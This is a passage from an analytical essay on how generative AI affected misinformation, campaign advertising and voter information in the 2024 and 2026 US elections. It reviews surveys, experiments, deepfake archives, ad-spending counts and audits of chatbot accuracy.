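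Even if AI fakes deceived no one, news coverage could do damage by convincing people that the fakes were everywhere. The Brookings essay cites a poll in which 53% of Americans believed that AI misinformation would affect who won the 2024 presidential election. The authors point out that there was no evidence for this at the time. They also cite a study in which coverage of fake news lowered trust in the media.

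Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2023 and found that 83.4% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could be used to spread misinformation during the election. People who followed news about AI more often were more likely to be concerned, and so were people who got that news from television. Using AI tools made no clear difference.

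This is consistent with the idea that coverage creates alarm, but worried people may also seek out more news about AI. The television audience was also older, and Yan and colleagues didn't measure whether the coverage was alarming. Their question is also limited because someone can reasonably be concerned that AI "could be used" to spread falsehoods while still trusting newspapers and election results. The survey shows widespread worry, which is only the first step towards the loss of trust feared in the essay.

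Politicians can exploit that worry through the liar's dividend, dismissing real evidence as fake. Besides Elon Musk, the essay mentions defendants on trial for the January 6 attack on the Capitol, who suggested in court that AI might have generated the video evidence against them. Voters lack the procedures for detecting forgeries that courts have developed over centuries.

Experiments suggest that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a real scandal fake, though this depends on the evidence. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, describe five studies with over 15,000 American adults, conducted from 2020 to 2022. Participants learned about a real political scandal, such as an offensive remark, from a video or a transcript. Some then saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation or a deepfake, while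 others saw an apology, a plain denial or no response.

Falsely claiming that a real scandal was fake helped politicians when people had read about the scandal. In one study, 44% of participants who read about a scandal refused to support the politician, but only 32% to 34% refused when the politician made this claim. It worked even on supporters of the opposing party. The researchers mostly found no benefit when people had watched a video instead. They also found no sign that such claims reduced trust in the media, which counts against the broader fear that talk of fakes makes people distrust everything.

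The result for video is the most likely to be out of date. Participants in 2022 had little reason to think that an ordinary-looking clip of a politician was fake, but convincing AI video is now familiar. Schiff and colleagues saw hints in their latest study that false claims of deepfakes become more effective as people learn more about the technology. Until someone repeats the experiment with viewers who know what current video generators can do, it would be unwise to assume that video still stops politicians from benefiting when they falsely call real footage fake. The researchers found some evidence that fact-checking can remove this benefit, but only some voters will look for a fact-check or trust the organisation that wrote it.

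## What the 2024 and 2026 elections showed and which data were missing

In July 2024, four months before the presidential election, Sanderson's centre started collecting examples of generative AI in American campaigns. According to CSMaP's *Launching the AI Political Archive* (2024), the centre worked with the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants and the Center on Technology Policy, then at the University of North Carolina. News coverage had concentrated on a few deepfakes, but the partners also wanted to collect harmless and routine uses, especially from state and local races, which get far less attention.

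### Why the archive stopped at 71

The partners hoped political consultants would send in their own work, and they let the public add examples too. Consultants sent very little, perhaps because voters mostly dislike AI in campaigns, so research assistants at New York University did most of the collecting. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) reported in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, a follow-up essay for Brookings, that the archive ended with 71 examples, many of which had already made national news.

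The assistants searched the public ad libraries of Meta and Google. Both companies required some political advertisers to declare AI-made content and showed the declaration as a small grey line reading "digitally created". But the exported data had no yes-or-no column for this label, so the team couldn't filter for it and had to look through the ads by hand.

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta concluded in March 2025 that the worst predictions about AI and the 2024 election had not come true. They saw no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the general election. But they thought it equally rash to declare the fears wrong, because nobody had enough data to do so. Tucker did not co-write this essay, so it gives Sanderson's view rather than a joint one. It is also more cautious than the January 2024 essay.

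### Firmer verdicts on 2024

One conclusion that Brennen and his co-authors considered premature was that "political misinformation is not an AI problem". Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had used that phrase in the subtitle of *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's worldwide list of AI use in the 2024 elections.

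In 39 of the cases they found no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. They estimated that content similar to each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Much of the year's false content was made without AI. Someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made ones.

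Kapoor and Narayanan attributed the pattern to demand. People look for stories that fit what they already believe, so additional false stories compete for the same readers. Most of those readers already agree with the message, so a crude fake is good enough for them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates are convincing for a single item, since a few hundred dollars is a small obstacle to someone who wants one fake recording of a president. But ten thousand different recordings at $300 each would cost $3 million, and AI removes most of that cost. Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably reply that the audience doesn't grow with the number of recordings. That may well be right, but it comes from their theory of demand, and the 78 cases don't test it.

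Simon and Altay (2025) similarly argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that other influences overshadowed AI in the 2024 elections, above all politicians' willingness to lie and break norms. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they gave more weight to the audience than to the supply of content. They cited an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. They also cited an eight-month social media advertising campaign, aimed at two million persuadable voters, that produced small differences in turnout.

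This is strong evidence that mass persuasion is difficult, but most of it is not about AI. Simon and Altay say they were sceptical before 2024 for the same reasons. So the election was consistent with their prediction but did little to test it. It would have looked much the same if AI had moved a few thousand votes in places where nobody was measuring.

### What a list of cases can show

A collection of known cases proves that certain uses happened and sets a minimum for how many there were. Estimating the total is harder, but the overlap between independent lists can help. Suppose two teams search independently and each finds 70 cases. If 35 cases appear on both lists, each team found about half of what exists, so the total is about 140. If only seven appear on both, each found about a tenth, so the total is about 700. Real lists of election deepfakes draw on much of the same news coverage,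 so they will overlap even if they all miss the same large number of obscure cases, and the estimate would then be too low.

The lists are weakest on text, because an article written with AI usually looks like any other article, whereas a strange-looking video attracts attention. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. A researcher quoted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) said that some outlets published them. OpenAI could see how the operatives used ChatGPT, but a research assistant scrolling through an ad library could not have found the operation.

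Even a complete list of cases would not show how many votes changed, because researchers would also need to know who saw each item and what similar people who didn't see it believed and did. The best-known American fake of 2024, a robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice, told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million, but Kapoor and Narayanan could not say how the call affected turnout.

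### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

AI was far more visible in the 2026 campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election advertising, had identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle. By May 2026 it had found 33 such ads and about $20 million of spending on them. In *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), it reported 164 ads and just under $80 million of spending by early September. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the count had reached 220 ads in 34 states by mid-October. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of them and Democrats for 12%.

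After the election, Deck (2026) put the total at $187 million and the Republican share at 90% in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item based on a report by Poynter, a journalism institute. Deck doesn't say who did the counting, so the total may not be an update of Wesleyan's figure.

These sums are much larger than in 2024 but still small compared with the rest of campaign spending. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports $267 million of advertising for Republican Senate candidates and $196 million for Democratic ones in the two weeks from 28 September to 11 October. The $137 million spent on AI-made ads over the whole cycle is less than a third of that two-week total.

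Wesleyan says its totals are also too low. Its researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and watched for visuals that looked AI-made. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that this method catches obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back, but misses subtler uses. Closer attention could account for some of the growth since 2024, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from $50,000 to $137 million.

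The argument about demand only partly applies to paid advertising, because a campaign that buys a television slot reaches whoever is watching, while a false post has to attract readers and persuade some of them to share it. Ordinary ads reach those viewers too, but they usually change few votes. AI would matter if its ads persuaded more people than the ads they replaced, or if cheaper production let campaigns advertise where they otherwise couldn't. Spending totals, even final ones, don't show whether either happened. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral impact was yet to be seen. A useful study would show some voters the AI version of an ad, others a conventional version and others neither, and then compare their votes.

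### Satire, disclosure and deception

Many of the 2026 ads were too absurd to fool anyone. In Georgia, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), the Republican Burt Jones ran an ad that showed his opponent shovelling money into a furnace and inflating a hot air balloon with his own breath. Another showed an elephant with Donald Trump's hair. But Axios also reports that Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, used AI to make a crowd look bigger in one of her ads. That is more likely to mislead than the elephant, because it gives viewers no reason to doubt it.

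A series of ads about James Talarico, who became the Democratic nominee in the same race, is harder to classify. PolitiFact describes a lifelike Talarico who appears to proclaim that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" as a woman hurries her children past. Texans who follow politics would probably recognise this as mockery, but someone who had never seen Talarico might not.

Only 27% of the AI-made ads Wesleyan had found by October carried an AI disclaimer. Since a disclaimer makes an ad easier to find, the share among all AI-made ads is probably lower. No federal law required a disclaimer, but more than 30 states had passed some kind of law on AI-made media in political ads by June, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

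A missing disclaimer is a poor measure of deception, though, because an unlabelled cartoon elephant misleads nobody and a labelled but realistic fake can still mislead anyone who looks away before the label appears. Voters seem to care more about the content. In a survey that Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they had never said. Wesleyan's $137 million covers satire, enhanced crowds and invented quotations, so it is not the amount that campaigns spent on deceiving people.

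### Chatbots that answer voters

In January 2024 Sanderson, Messing and Tucker mostly treated AI as a way to make content that people would then see on social media. They didn't discuss the possibility that voters would ask the AI questions directly. By 2026 some voters did, though only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. Bode and Groome (2026) report this figure in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, an account of a meeting that CSMAP co-hosted just before the vote.

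That figure probably understates how many people read election information written by AI, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results even when users haven't asked for them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports a survey in which about two in five voters had already received election details from such a summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source.

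Most people seem to want facts from chatbots. Jonathan Nagler, who directs CSMAP with Tucker, found in records of real conversations with Grok and ChatGPT that between 5% and 18% of queries were political. People asked factual questions, such as when an election takes place, much more often than they asked whom to vote for. Ordinary use is therefore quite different from the persuasion experiments, in which researchers told chatbots to argue for one side.

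When people want facts, accuracy matters more than persuasiveness. Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. About 92% to 95% of the answers were accurate, but accuracy was lower when the question was in Spanish. An error rate of 5% to 8% would be low in casual conversation, but it is rather high for information about polling places. Someone who goes to the wrong one may lose their vote without changing their mind, and studies of attitudes would miss that harm.

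Chatbots handled familiar falsehoods well. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, gave six of them false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, and all six refused to endorse them even when pressed. They did make small mistakes. Claude, for example, wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Most chatbots were bad at recognising AI-made pictures, including ones they had generated themselves. In 2023 Tucker had hoped that watermarks would make images easier to deal with than text. Ahmed writes that by October 2026 Google's Gemini had stopped adding the visible watermark it had put on its images in the spring.

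New rumours were more of a problem. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes tests by the company NewsGuard in which Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation the next morning when asked about Talarico. The sources cited in Google's summary didn't mention the accusation.

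Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, attributes this to a "data void", a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. In the first hours after a new lie appears, almost everything written about it may come from the people spreading it. Brandt thinks the Russians may have benefited without anyone having targeted the chatbots. NewsGuard's tests show that the tools could give the false answer, but not how many voters asked the question. The 850,000 viewers could have lived anywhere.

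Tucker has studied a slower version of the same process. In a 2026 paper in Nature, he and his colleagues found that state-controlled media can influence language models' answers because the models are partly trained on it. A government that fills the web with favourable articles for its own citizens may therefore affect what a chatbot tells everyone else, intentionally or not. This evidence covers what the models write, and we still need to know how readers respond. But it weakens the idea that extra supply matters only if people seek it out, since the models are trained on articles that hardly any voter would read.

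### The three proposals after two elections

In their January 2024 essay, Sanderson, Messing and Tucker asked for research funding, for tested ways to help the public resist misinformation, and for mandatory data sharing by platforms. They had an interest in the first and last of these, since they worked at a research centre that needs money and data. But the record since then supports much of what they asked for.

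More money for research could pay for experiments on AI-made ads or repeated audits of chatbots, but it wouldn't have helped the AI Political Archive much. Its assistants could have read more ads by hand but still couldn't have searched for the labels. Research is also slow. The study that removed untrustworthy sources from Facebook feeds in 2020 came out in July 2026, and findings on the 2026 midterms could take just as long if researchers have to negotiate for data first.

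The word "tested" is important in the proposal on public resilience because common advice can backfire. Teachers and fact-checkers often advise people who doubt a story to search for it online. Kevin Aslett, Sanderson, Tucker and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments, published in Nature in December 2023. They asked participants to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search for information first. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles. A browser extension recorded what their searches returned, and the effect was concentrated among people who got low-quality results.

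The experiments aren't a reason to stop checking claims, because searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, and it works better once reliable outlets have covered a claim. But the Talarico episode suggests that asking a chatbot instead doesn't solve the problem in the first day, when a fake released late in a campaign has its effect. For questions about how to vote, Ahmed's advice to ask the local election office is safer, though it won't help anyone judge an accusation against a candidate.

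The case for mandatory data access is the strongest of the three. The archive failed largely because two companies held the labels and didn't release them in a usable form. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta doubted that Congress would pass comprehensive technology regulation in the next few years, so they turned to the states. They suggested public archives of digital political ads, or requiring platforms to report AI use in machine-readable form.

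Such a rule would be easy to carry out but would miss a good deal. If an advertiser hid its use of AI, the new column would stay blank unless the platform detected it, and ads on broadcast television would not appear in Meta's or Google's libraries at all. The bill that the 2024 essay endorsed would not have helped with chatbots either, because it left out AI companies. To find out how many Texans received the false answer about Talarico, researchers would need records of users' questions and the chatbots' answers from Google and Microsoft. Sanderson and Tucker had proposed in 2023 that users donate such records. Donations could reveal common habits, but a few thousand volunteers might not include anyone who asked about Talarico that morning.
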